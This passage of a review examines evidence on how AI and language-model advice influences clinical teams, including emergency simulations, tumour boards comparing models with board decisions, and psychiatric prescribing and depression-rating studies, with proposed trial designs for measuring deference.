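Unsafe advice made physicians more likely to want a colleague's opinion. They asked for a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. After safe advice, the figure was 36%, not significantly lower than at the start. Junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). These were only stated wishes, since no senior colleague ever came, and asking for help in a simulation is easier than calling a consultant at night. Still,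 recommendations that looked wrong seem to have encouraged physicians to seek discussion. A subtle error would probably not do this, because physicians have to suspect a problem before asking about it.

The nurse was the only colleague actually present. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. These attempts failed in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior physicians who had intended to stop the unsafe dose were persuaded to let it go ahead. No physician switched from accepting an unsafe dose to stopping it.

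Two cases are too few to estimate how often a colleague can persuade a doctor to follow bad advice. The nurse also followed a script and, unlike a real nurse, couldn't point to a change in the patient or answer questions freely. Festor and colleagues point out that on a real ward the physician usually sets a blood pressure target and the nurse adjusts the dose to reach it. In the simulation the physician adjusted the dose, so it probably understates how much the two would normally need to talk.

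### Replacing discussion or feeding it

A ventilator reading of unusually small breaths doesn't name a disease, so somebody on the team has to say what it means, and in doing so offers a hypothesis or an objection. ChatGPT can supply the finished answer, and a team that accepts it has nothing left to discuss. This difference would explain why the ventilator was associated with more talk in good teams and ChatGPT with less. But the explanation is only plausible, because the two studies also differed in the participants' experience, the language they used and how well they knew the machine.

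Two experiments suggest that an AI would help clinicians less if it supplied information without recommendations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested displays for the care of injured children with 35 trauma specialists. An AI summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve their diagnoses, but a summary with recommendations did, and neither display slowed them down. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians imperfect advice on six difficult cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw less prescriptive advice. Following every recommendation would have given only 31.8%, so the physicians were improving on the advice rather than simply following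 it.

Both experiments tested people working alone, however, so they could not show how a recommendation affects team discussion. A recommendation could make each physician more accurate but also lead a nurse not to mention an observation they would otherwise have shared. Measuring that trade-off would require a trial with whole teams.

Who can see the screen may also matter. In the Finnish trial, the team had one laptop. Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, describe a system that guides a team through a child's cardiac arrest. One nurse records events on a tablet, and a 65-inch wall screen shows everyone the treatment steps, timers and completed tasks. The team leader and the nurse preparing the drugs also wear headsets that display guidance for their own roles.

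The trial by Cheng and colleagues involved 18 teams of qualified staff from hospitals in Calgary and Geneva. Teams with the system scored 39.2 out of 54 for teamwork, compared with 35.8 for teams with a printed pocket card (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.8 to 5.9). Their leaders also reported a lighter workload. So a screen need not damage teamwork, at least when everyone can see it and it shows the next step. The evidence is not strong because the raters could see which teams had the system, and those teams had walked through a practice case beforehand while the others read their cards. The system also follows an established treatment algorithm and doesn't give diagnostic opinions, so the trial did not test what happens when a team disagrees with a machine.

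Teams can also use a language model to get people to talk. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 online groups chose a city for a sporting event, a hidden-profile task like the one Stasser and Titus used. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, while others had a human facilitator, a single message encouraging them to share information, or no help. Facilitation could increase how much information members shared, but neither the model nor the human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. Some facts still went unmentioned, which was apparently enough to keep groups on the wrong answer. As with the drop in talk in Finland, a change in how much a team talks is therefore not enough to show whether the model helped or harmed its work.

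No published trial appears to have tested a current language model in whole teams of qualified clinicians during a simulated emergency. Shaikh and Eppich describe the science of human–AI teaming as "in its infancy". They add that the standard teamwork scales, including the one used in the cardiac-arrest trial, were designed for interaction between people and do not measure whether a team questions an AI's advice or overrides it for good reason. The Swiss method of coding what comes directly after each consultation would suit such a trial well if the researchers also recorded the model's answers and randomly assigned which teams had access to the model.

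## Tumour boards: language models in real cancer meetings

Tumour boards are easier to study than emergency teams because each case has a written file and ends in a written decision. Researchers can give the same file to a language model and compare its answer with the board's decision. Most studies have made only this comparison, without showing the board the model's answer, so they measure how often a model and a board agree but not how boards use a model's advice.

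### Preparing the case, or advising before or after the discussion

A model that only prepares the case can still influence the board's decisions. A commentary from CancerNetwork (2026) describes AI that gathers pathology reports, imaging findings, genetic data, earlier treatments and guidelines into a summary before the board meets. The specialists still make every decision, but they reason from the summary. If it leaves out a course of radiotherapy from five years ago, the surgeon, the radiologist and the oncologist can all make the same mistake, even if they never see a recommendation from the model.

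*Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration* (Hall, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied AI support for this kind of preparation. According to CHI 2026 map, an online guide to papers from the conference where the work was presented, clinicians could remain overconfident in the AI's summaries and sceptical of its recommendations, even when they had links to the sources. If so, they are less careful with the summaries than with the recommendations, even though the model's influence is harder to notice in the summaries.

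A model that gives its advice before the discussion is in effect the first speaker. Its advice can raise an option while there is still time to discuss it, but members may anchor on that advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathologists' estimates shifted towards the AI's, and time pressure made the shift stronger. The British boards described earlier had only about three minutes per patient.

If the board decides before it sees the model's advice, its judgement is independent and on record. The model's judgement is independent too, as long as nobody has told it the board's plan. But by then the members have agreed on a treatment in front of each other and may not want to reopen the question.

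### Two small models at a German hospital

Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested advice given after the board's decision at the university hospital in Mainz. They ran two small models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop, so no patient data left the hospital. For each of 17 patients, both models received the board's registration form, which contained the diagnosis, test reports, earlier treatment and the question to be settled. The prompt asked for a recommendation of at most 100 words that gave priority to German guidelines. The researchers did not supply the guidelines, so the models had to rely on their training.

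Between 8 and 12 members discussed each patient as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed. They saw the two recommendations only after reaching a decision. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change a decision only if a recommendation included a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged.

The board changed one of 17 decisions (6%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 29%). A staging scan had shown a secondary finding that nobody had yet checked. Gemma flagged this, and the board added a follow-up examination. The members could confirm the omission from the patient's records, so they did not have to rely on the model.

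Members also rated the advice in anonymous questionnaires, with a median of six ratings per case.

| | Gemma 3 12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating for medical adequacy, out of 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ratings that said the advice could improve the decision | 28 of 93 (30%) | 19 of 83 (23%) |
| Ratings that said the advice was potentially hazardous | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |
| Same aim as the board (cure or palliation) | 16 of 17 patients | 10 of 17 |
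| Same first-line treatment as the board | 6 of 17 patients | 7 of 17 |

Gemma made the only useful catch, but its output also drew more warnings about hazards. The models sometimes missed earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents or mistook a biopsy for surgery to remove the tumour, and one invented a disease called "pulmocarcinoma". For five patients, gpt-oss-20b called for a further scan before it would recommend anything else.

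Gemma agreed with the board on the aim of treatment for 16 of the 17 patients. The board aimed for a cure in 15 of the 17, so a program that always answered "cure" would have agreed with it on only one fewer patient.

Members judged in 30% of ratings that Gemma's advice could improve the decision, but only one decision changed, which is harder to explain. The ethics committee's rule may have kept the board from changing more decisions, or the members may have been reluctant to reopen a settled case. Perhaps one or two members liked a suggestion that the others rejected. These explanations are guesses, because Buhr and colleagues did not record how each member would have voted before and after reading the advice.

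### The 136 changed decisions in Bangalore

A much larger study used the same order before hospitals had access to today's language models. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues presented *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases* at the 2019 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. They tested IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments and cited evidence for them. Between 2016 and 2018, the tumour board at a cancer centre in Bangalore decided on treatment for 1,000 patients with breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer. The board saw Watson's advice after each decision and changed its decision in 136 cases (13.6%).

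The board attributed 55% of the changes to recent evidence Watson had supplied for a newer treatment, and 30% to Watson offering an alternative that suited the patient better. It attributed the remaining 15% to new insights from genetic and other patient data or from growing clinical experience.

Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", but they did not show that the changes were improvements. Their abstract reports no patient outcomes, and no outside experts compared the old plans with the new ones. The board's reasons don't show improvement either, because Watson provided evidence along with its recommendation, and a board that deferred to Watson could have given the same reasons.

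Later accounts treated the changes as a success. Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Role of AI with Tumor Boards* (2019), by a medical officer at IBM Watson Health, lists them among early signs that AI improves care decisions. It also calls the study retrospective, but the abstract describes it as prospective. The trade association COCIR also described the study in *AI in Clinical Decision Making* (2020), with IBM Watson Health as its source.

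The abstract also reports that Watson and the board agreed in 92% of cases, but doesn't specify whether this was measured before or after the board changed its decisions. If it was measured before, they disagreed in only 80 cases, so at least 56 of the 136 changes came in cases where they already agreed. That could happen if Watson listed several acceptable treatments and the board switched from one to another. If it was measured afterwards and every change brought the board into agreement with Watson, the original agreement was only about 78%.

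A board may also change some decisions when it considers a case a second time. Somashekhar and colleagues don't describe any cases that the board reconsidered without Watson's advice, so some of the 136 changes might have happened anyway.

### Agreement in Hyderabad and Split

More recent studies have mostly measured concordance, the rate at which the model's recommendation matches the board's. *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, an article in ESMO Daily Reporter, the news service of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), describes one such study, published in 2026 in the society's journal *ESMO Real World Data and Digital Oncology*. A board in Hyderabad and ChatGPT, running GPT-4 or GPT-5, separately assessed 106 patients with cancers at 21 sites in the body. On the main question about each patient, they agreed fully in 54.7% of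 cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Agreement was highest on whether to aim for a cure, and lower on drug treatment and further tests.

In the partly concordant cases, evaluators preferred ChatGPT's recommendation more often than the board's, by 19.8% to 13.2%. These figures add up to 33%, so they must be shares of all 106 patients, or 21 cases against 14. If each of the 35 choices had been a coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time. ESMO Daily Reporter does not identify the evaluators or report whether they knew which recommendation came from ChatGPT. The preference is therefore weak evidence that the board would have done better by following ChatGPT.

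*Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, GPT-5-Thinking and one from DeepSeek, with the tumour board at a hospital in Split, Croatia. The researchers gave the models the board's actual paperwork for 100 lung-cancer cases, without its conclusions. Two oncologists from other hospitals then graded the board's decisions and the models' recommendations, all unlabelled, from 1 to 5.

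The board decided the first 50 cases before it knew about the comparison and the other 50 afterwards. Its average grade was 4.14 for the first 50 and 4.34 for the other 50, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .13). The board never saw the models' advice, so this tests only whether doctors decide differently when they know that researchers will compare them with an AI.

The board received a single overall grade, which is closer to the models' grade for overall usefulness than to their average across scans, pathology tests and treatment. For overall usefulness, GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.82 and 4.50 in the two halves, and DeepSeek scored 4.18 and 4.16. In the second half, GPT-5-Thinking was only 0.16 points ahead of the board and DeepSeek was behind it. GPT-5-Thinking's averages across the three separate grades were 4.90 and 4.79, well above the board's overall grades.

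Before the two graders settled their differences, one gave the board's decisions an average score of 4.26 and the other 3.30, a wider gap than any between the scores of GPT-5-Thinking and the board. Viculin and colleagues add that a model's checklist-style answer may score well on such scales. The boards in Mainz wrote a median of 20 words per patient. If those in Split were similarly brief, the graders could easily have guessed which answers came from a machine.

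### Why concordance cannot detect deference

*The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, a systematic review, found concordance rates from 16% to 100%. Part of the variation comes from what researchers count as a match. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards*, ChatGPT-4o fully matched the board in 56.1% of 98 cases, similar to the rate in Hyderabad, and completely disagreed in only 2%. Another 18.4% of its answers mixed correct advice with errors, which researchers using a different scale might have counted as disagreement.

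A model's rate of agreement with a tumour board means little without knowing how often doctors agree with one another. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compared ChatGPT-4 and an independent specialist with a board on the same 101 patients. The specialist matched the board in 90% of cases and ChatGPT-4 in 76%, so the model was 14 percentage points below a human colleague. Even simulated boards made only of models can look impressive by this measure. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, GPT-5 matched a real board in 78% to 87% of cases.

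A model can also give different advice when asked about the same case again. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, the model's advice was fully consistent across repeated questions in only 37.2% of 242 gynaecological cases. The result of a single comparison with the board therefore depends partly on which answer is used.

Some disagreements between a model and a tumour board come from missing information. In *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, GPT-4 and the board disagreed about 12 patients, and the researchers attributed three of those disagreements to incomplete referral data. A model can reason well from the file and still miss something that a surgeon knows from examining the patient.

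BEACON, a French study, deals with some of these problems. According to Tundra Space, a site that copies trial registrations, two independent boards for each cancer site judge the same invented cases, which shows how far expert boards differ. The study also counts recommendations that could cause serious harm, because "concordance alone can conceal dangerous errors", according to the copy of the registration in TrialX's *benchmarking large language models*.

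Researchers cannot tell from agreement alone who influenced whom. Suppose that, working independently, a board would offer a patient surgery and a model would recommend chemotherapy with radiotherapy. In one hospital, the patient's file includes a letter with the words "planned for surgery", and the model repeats that plan. In another, the board reads the model's advice and drops surgery. If the same thing happens with 100 patients, both hospitals report 100% concordance, although every patient is offered surgery in the first and chemotherapy with radiotherapy in the second. A third hospital, where the board and model reached the same answers independently, would also report 100%.

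### Voting before and after the advice

To detect deference, researchers would need to know what the board thought before it saw the advice and what it would have decided without it. A trial could work like this:

1. Each member privately records a preferred treatment. The board then discusses the patient and records a provisional decision.
2. The model receives the file with earlier treatment plans removed, and the software stores its recommendation for every patient.
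3. A computer randomly chooses whether the board sees the recommendation. The board reconsiders the case either way.
4. Members vote privately again, and the board records its final decision.
5. Experts who do not know where each plan came from compare the provisional decision, the final decision and the model's recommendation. Researchers also follow what happens to the patients.

The first vote fits easily into some boards' routines. At the hospital in Van, Türkiye, described in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, the treating physician sends each patient's information to all members a week before the meeting, so members could reply with their preferred treatment.

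The analysis would start with the patients for whom the provisional decision differed from the model's recommendation. The software stores the hidden recommendations as well, so researchers can identify these patients in both groups. The effect of the advice is then

influence = S(shown) − S(hidden),

where S is the share of these patients for whom the board ends up choosing the model's treatment. If the board does so for 40% when it sees the advice and for 10% when it merely reconsiders, the influence is 30 percentage points.

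Influence of 30 points could still be good or bad. If it were 50 points in cases where the experts preferred the model's plan and 10 points where they preferred the board's, the board would be distinguishing good advice from bad fairly well. If it were 30 points in both, the board would be deferring to the model regardless of the quality of its advice. The private votes would also show who changed their mind first. The model might have persuaded several members, or only the senior surgeon, whom the rest then followed.

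Such a trial need not be very large. If the advice changed 13.6% of all decisions, as in Bangalore, and reconsidering alone changed 5%, about 350 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The British teams that Soukup and colleagues filmed discussed about 27 patients per meeting, so one such board would need about 13 meetings. Showing that patients live longer would be much harder. If the advice changed treatment for one patient in ten and each change raised that patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, survival in the whole group would rise by only one percentage point. Detecting that would take tens of thousands of patients, or fewer if the trial followed only those for whom the board and the model initially disagreed.

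Hiding advice also raises an ethical problem, because a hidden recommendation might mention an unchecked scan finding like the one in Mainz. A clinician outside the board could read all the hidden recommendations and, after the second vote, report anything urgent the board had missed.

*Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT*, a trial by Sun Yat-Sen Memorial Hospital in Guangzhou, uses random assignment but no other part of this design. Forty junior doctors with three to five years' experience are to write treatment reports on 20 patients. One group can consult a language model, while the other uses Google, journals and textbooks. Three experts then score the reports. The registration does not mention recording the doctors' opinions before they see the model's output, holding a live board or following up patients.

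The trial can therefore show whether access to a model improves junior doctors' reports, but not whether they defer to it. A doctor who copies a good recommendation without thinking will score as well as one who checks it against the scans. If the doctors in the model group wrote a short plan before opening the model, the trial would at least show which of them changed their minds.

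## Psychiatric teams: a schizophrenia case conference and a prescribing experiment

A tumour board can check some of a model's claims against a scan or a biopsy, but a psychiatric team rarely has anything comparable. Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025) point out in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders* that psychiatric assessment depends on interpreting what patients say about their experiences, whereas many other fields rely heavily on laboratory tests and imaging. Maas, Franssen and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* that more biological data often can't resolve psychiatrists' uncertainty.

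Some of the team's work also has no single right answer. A formulation is an account of why a person became ill when they did. For a young man who has started hearing voices, it might stress cannabis, his father's death or a family history of psychosis, and all three may have contributed. If a psychologist drops the bereavement after reading a model's formulation about cannabis, a grader can't simply mark the change as an error. Decisions about risk are hard to check because, when a team detains a patient on a model's advice and the patient comes to no harm, the detention may have prevented a suicide or may have been unnecessary.

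Researchers can still measure whether a model changed a psychiatric decision by recording what the clinicians thought before and after. To judge whether the change was an improvement, they need a substitute for the right answer, such as an expert panel, a guideline or a questionnaire that the patient fills in. Their result depends partly on which substitute they choose.

### One patient with schizophrenia

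*Is There a Role for Artificial Intelligence in the Multidisciplinary Team?* (Kitchen and Johnston, 2026) compared psychiatrists with a language model on a single case of treatment-resistant schizophrenia. Schizophrenia is usually called treatment-resistant when symptoms persist despite adequate treatment with at least two antipsychotics. The main remaining drug is clozapine, which can work when others fail, but patients taking it need regular monitoring because it can harm the heart and the blood.

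About 50 clinicians, including 32 consultant psychiatrists, discussed the anonymised history at an online academic meeting of a health trust in Northern Ireland. The case presenter noted the consultants' priorities and condensed them into themes. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model from OpenAI, received the same history in a single conversation, along with the Maudsley Prescribing Guidelines, a handbook of psychiatric drug treatment.

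The consultants concentrated on clozapine, asking whether the patient had ever had an adequate trial of it, why it had been stopped, and whether they could restart it under monitoring. They also wanted to make sure the patient actually received treatment, for example through long-acting injections of haloperidol, which the patient had tolerated before. The model's output covered broadly similar themes and presented the options in a clearer order. Both even included allopurinol, a gout drug, as a possible addition.

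Each side also raised an option that the other did not. The consultants suggested seeking advice from a tertiary service, a specialist centre for the most complex cases, because substance misuse, risk and the patient's social circumstances complicated the decision about clozapine. The model suggested electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which nobody at the meeting openly proposed. In ECT, doctors use an electric current to induce a brief seizure under anaesthetic.

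Some of the psychiatrists may have considered ECT but thought it impractical for this patient, or kept the idea to themselves in front of dozens of colleagues. Kitchen and Johnston credit the consultants with a sense of what was feasible, given local services and how the patient engaged with care. That would be harder for a model to judge from a history and a handbook.

The agreement between the consultants and the model is also weak evidence. British psychiatrists widely use the Maudsley guidelines, so both may have been drawing on the same book.

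Neither the consultants nor the model had access to the other's ideas, so the comparison can't show influence. It measures only concordance, with the same limits as in tumour boards, and for only one patient. The presenter also reduced many people's views to one list, which could easily have omitted a consultant's dissent. The model's themes came from a conversation that the person typing the questions may have steered, especially if they already knew what the consultants had said. Kitchen and Johnston conclude that their findings support using AI as a supervised aid, but one case offers limited support for that conclusion. They ask that future studies plan the comparison in advance and use more than one independent rater.

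The case conference could have measured the model's influence by having the consultants vote privately before and after reading its themes, as a tumour board could. If three had favoured ECT before and 12 afterwards, the themes would probably have changed several minds. This comparison would not have required deciding whether ECT was right for this patient.

### Choosing an antidepressant with a simulated machine

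*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run in August 2019, before clinicians had language models to consult. The researchers asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for invented patients.

Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios in random order. Five came without advice, and the other 12 came with a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past patients' records. Jacobs and colleagues had written the recommendations themselves, eight correct and four incorrect. They attributed each one to a different model so that clinicians would not form a general view of how accurate the models were.

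The experiment used ratings from five experts in psychiatric drugs in place of a right answer. For each patient, they rated 24 antidepressants as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0), and the most common rating became the drug's score. In one scenario, the incorrect recommendation was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

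| Advice | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Incorrect | 0.299 |
| All 12 recommendations together | 0.356 |

Incorrect advice significantly lowered clinicians' scores, whereas the small gain from correct advice could be due to chance. Overall, clinicians did no better with the recommendations than without them, although accepting all 12 would have given a score of 0.667.

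Correct advice raised the average score by 0.027 points and incorrect advice lowered it by 0.058. With effects of that size, a model would have to be right in more than about 68% of cases to help, and one that was right in 90% would raise the average by less than 0.02. Clinicians seem to have ignored most of the advice, good and bad. If those who switched would otherwise have had average scores, about 4% switched to the recommended drug when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. These estimates are very rough, but they show no sign of appropriate reliance.

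The clinicians rated their confidence almost the same after incorrect advice (3.62 out of 5) as without advice (3.67). They also rated incorrect recommendations almost as helpful as correct ones (3.40 compared with 3.52).

Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanation. Some recommendations had none, and some had an empty one, which stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Others listed four details from the patient's history or gave experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Scores were lowest, at 0.262, when incorrect advice came with the four details, but this was not significantly different from the 0.298 for incorrect advice with no explanation. Jacobs and colleagues take the low score as a sign that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but it is safer to conclude only that the explanations didn't protect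 clinicians from bad advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a similar problem with citations among general physicians using a language model. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when a citation supported it and 34% when none did. Physicians who had been right kept their answer despite wrong advice 92% of the time when no citation supported the advice and 35% when one did. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, and those already convinced by the advice may have been more likely to decide that the citation supported it.

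The clinicians' unaided score in the antidepressant experiment, 0.357, was below the score the experts gave to a fair choice. Clinicians with around ten years' prescribing experience may choose that badly. Some may also have answered carelessly, since Jacobs and colleagues recruited them over two days through social media and personal contacts. The experts all came from the north-eastern United States and may have had preferences that competent colleagues elsewhere don't share. Only three of the five experts had to agree on a drug's score, so some of the recorded errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

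Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning were more confident, but their choices were slightly less accurate.

### The same advice from a psychiatrist or an AI

The critics of the first Lahore trial wanted to know whether a colleague's bad advice would have done as much damage as a chatbot's. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) tested part of this question. It showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists, more than half of them still in training, notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, and the same text was randomly attributed to either an AI or the patient's own psychiatrist.

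Two of the four recommendations contradicted clinical guidelines. One of these was to reduce the dose of a drug on which the patient was improving. Participants rated their agreement with each recommendation and their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and the table shows the averages.

| Recommendation | Supposedly from an AI | Supposedly from a psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| Incorrect | 1.75 | 1.86 |

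Participants rated correct advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, and they rated incorrect advice about equally badly under either label. These results show no special trust in machines. But participants were told that the human adviser was treating the patient, and they may have valued the adviser's knowledge of her more than the fact that the adviser was human. The ratings also don't show what participants would have prescribed. The clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment also rated incorrect advice as less helpful, but still made worse choices after seeing it.

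Poor summaries were harder to recognise than incorrect recommendations. Two of them contained irrelevant details, and one left out the patient's side effects and major sources of stress. They still scored 2.95 on average, compared with 3.60 for good summaries and 1.80 for incorrect recommendations. Tumour boards that rely on a model's summary also risk overlooking such flaws.

Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, recorded physicians' decisions as well as their opinions. Twenty-two physicians, 13 of them psychiatrists, took part in the summer of 2022. They chose antidepressants for three fictional patients before and after using a simulated AI that displayed each drug's chance of ending the depression and its risk of three side effects. In one version, physicians saw only these probabilities. In another, the system ranked the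 drugs using weights that three senior psychiatrists had set for each outcome. In a third, physicians set the weights themselves with sliders.

Nobody scored the choices as right or wrong, and the case of one patient, Emma, shows why that would have been difficult. She was very worried about sexual side effects. Sertraline gave her a 46% chance of recovery and a 25% risk of sexual dysfunction, while the figures for bupropion were 39% and 5%. Suppose that a doctor compares the two drugs on these outcomes alone, giving weight w to recovery and 1 − w to avoiding sexual dysfunction. Ignoring the system's rescaling of the numbers, the drugs are equally good when

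0.46w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.39w + 0.95(1 − w),

which gives a w of about 0.74. If recovery matters more than that, sertraline is better, and otherwise bupropion is. The right weight depends on what Emma wants, so two doctors could follow the same predictions to different drugs without either making a mistake.

Physicians changed their first choice in 33.3% of cases with the sliders, 26.3% with probabilities alone and 15.8% with the experts' weights. These percentages appear to come from only six, five and three changes, so the order could easily be due to chance.

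The physicians' reports of how often they changed their minds were unreliable. They reported a change in 33 of the 66 cases. The software seems to have recorded only 14, and it had no record of a first choice in another ten cases. Even if the physicians changed their minds in all ten, at least nine of the reported changes didn't happen. Some physicians may have meant only that the system affected their reasoning, but a survey would still be a poor way to measure a model's influence on a team.

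A doctor could also use the sliders to adjust the weights until a preferred drug comes first. The doctor's own opinion would then appear as the result of a calculation. One physician said that the tool "confirmed the decision I had in mind", but it would be hard to tell whether this was real confirmation.

### How independent is a model's rating of depression?

If a team hid its views from a language model until the model had assessed the patient, the model's opinion would count as independent of the team's, but it might still depend heavily on the model's setup. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, examined this by combining 11 models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to create 880 automated raters.

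Each rater read transcripts of 189 interviews and estimated the participant's score on the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 24. A score of 10 or more suggests that the person needs further assessment. The participants had completed the questionnaire themselves before the interview, and Lin measured the raters' accuracy against those scores. The PHQ-8 is a screening tool, so the scores are not diagnoses.

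The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Much of the rest came from combinations, such as a model giving unusual scores with one answer format. No participant received the same screening result from all 880 raters. Half of the raters screened one person as positive even though that person's questionnaire score was 5, well below the cut-off.

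Two raters can rank people by severity equally well and still disagree about who needs help. Lin compared typical versions of two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which ranked participants almost equally well. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom had screened positive on their own questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points, even though the reversal had no clinical meaning.

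The title of Lin's paper slightly overstates the evidence, because the 880 raters included some that no clinic would use. But even among 44 raters with sensible settings, two chosen at random disagreed on 31% of participants. The models were small enough to run on a local computer and answered without writing out any reasoning. Larger models ranked people better and might be less sensitive to settings, though Lin found no improvement in their calibration, meaning how well their scores matched the questionnaire's scale.

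No clinicians rated Lin's transcripts, so the study can't show whether psychiatrists would have agreed with each other more often. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews, using an expert panel's ratings of 100 possible symptoms and signs as the standard. Pairs of clinicians disagreed 35.5% of the time. GPT-5.1, one of the two best models, was more accurate than about 64% of the clinicians, although it read transcripts while they watched recordings. It was right on 81% of items for the patient with depression but 60% for the one with schizophrenia, on whom the clinicians averaged 58%.

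Clinicians and models also made different errors. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that the panel did not, while models more often said that they couldn't assess an item. In a simulation, letting a model settle disagreements between two clinicians gave more accurate results than picking one clinician at random. No clinician saw the model's opinion, so the simulation doesn't show whether clinicians would have accepted good corrections and rejected bad ones.

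A team that deferred to a model like Mistral in Lin's study would send most patients for further assessment, while a team that deferred to Qwen would send few. Neither team would be likely to know that the choice of model had caused the difference. Local calibration reduces the problem. When Lin used the questionnaires of 40 participants to reset each rater's cut-off, accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%.

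Calibration changes how many people a rater flags, but usually not how the rater ranks them. When Lin made the better raters flag equal numbers, two raters still differed on 18% of participants. They differed from the participants' own questionnaires on 24%, so they shared some of their errors.

A model that reads a clinical interview also receives some of the interviewer's opinion. Lin gave the models only the interviewer's half of partly standardised interviews, and they still ranked participants slightly better than chance, probably because interviewers ask different follow-up questions when an answer worries them. On a ward, a psychiatrist who suspects psychosis will ask at length about voices, so the transcript will contain a lot about them. Deleting the suspected diagnosis from the notes would not remove those questions. A model could avoid this by interviewing the patient itself, but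 then its settings would affect the questions as well as the score.

### Over-trust and the missing trial

Clinicians have mixed views about how much their colleagues will trust AI. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one American health system. The interviews took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and recorded opinions rather than measuring behaviour. The doctors were generally hopeful, but some worried that colleagues would follow recommendations without considering information about the patient that the software lacked. One family doctor feared that trainees who learned to diagnose with AI would struggle if they later moved to a rural practice without it.

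Maas and colleagues analysed two group discussions among 22 eating-disorder and AI professionals in the Netherlands. Only one group discussed excessive trust in AI, which a clinician described among young future doctors. Both groups wanted a human to check the AI's output, although the experiments on bad advice suggest that such checks often fail. Another clinician thought that therapists tend to continue unsuccessful treatment for too long and that an AI system might alert them when to change it. A team that trusted such a system too little could then harm the patient.

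There is little evidence from psychiatry that younger doctors trust AI the most. Maslej and colleagues found that trainees and established psychiatrists responded similarly to the AI label, though their sample was small. Van Zyl warns psychologists about automation bias, but the experimental evidence comes from physicians.

PubMed does not appear to list any controlled study of a language model inside a psychiatric team. The closest work includes *Comparing clinical decision-making of AI technology to a multi-professional care team*, a protocol for a trial in online therapy for depression. The trial compares patients whose level of care is chosen by an AI with those whose level is chosen by a healthcare team, so the AI replaces the team's decision rather than advising the team. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a simulated setting for studying how psychologists work with AI on a diagnosis,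 but not a trial in team meetings.

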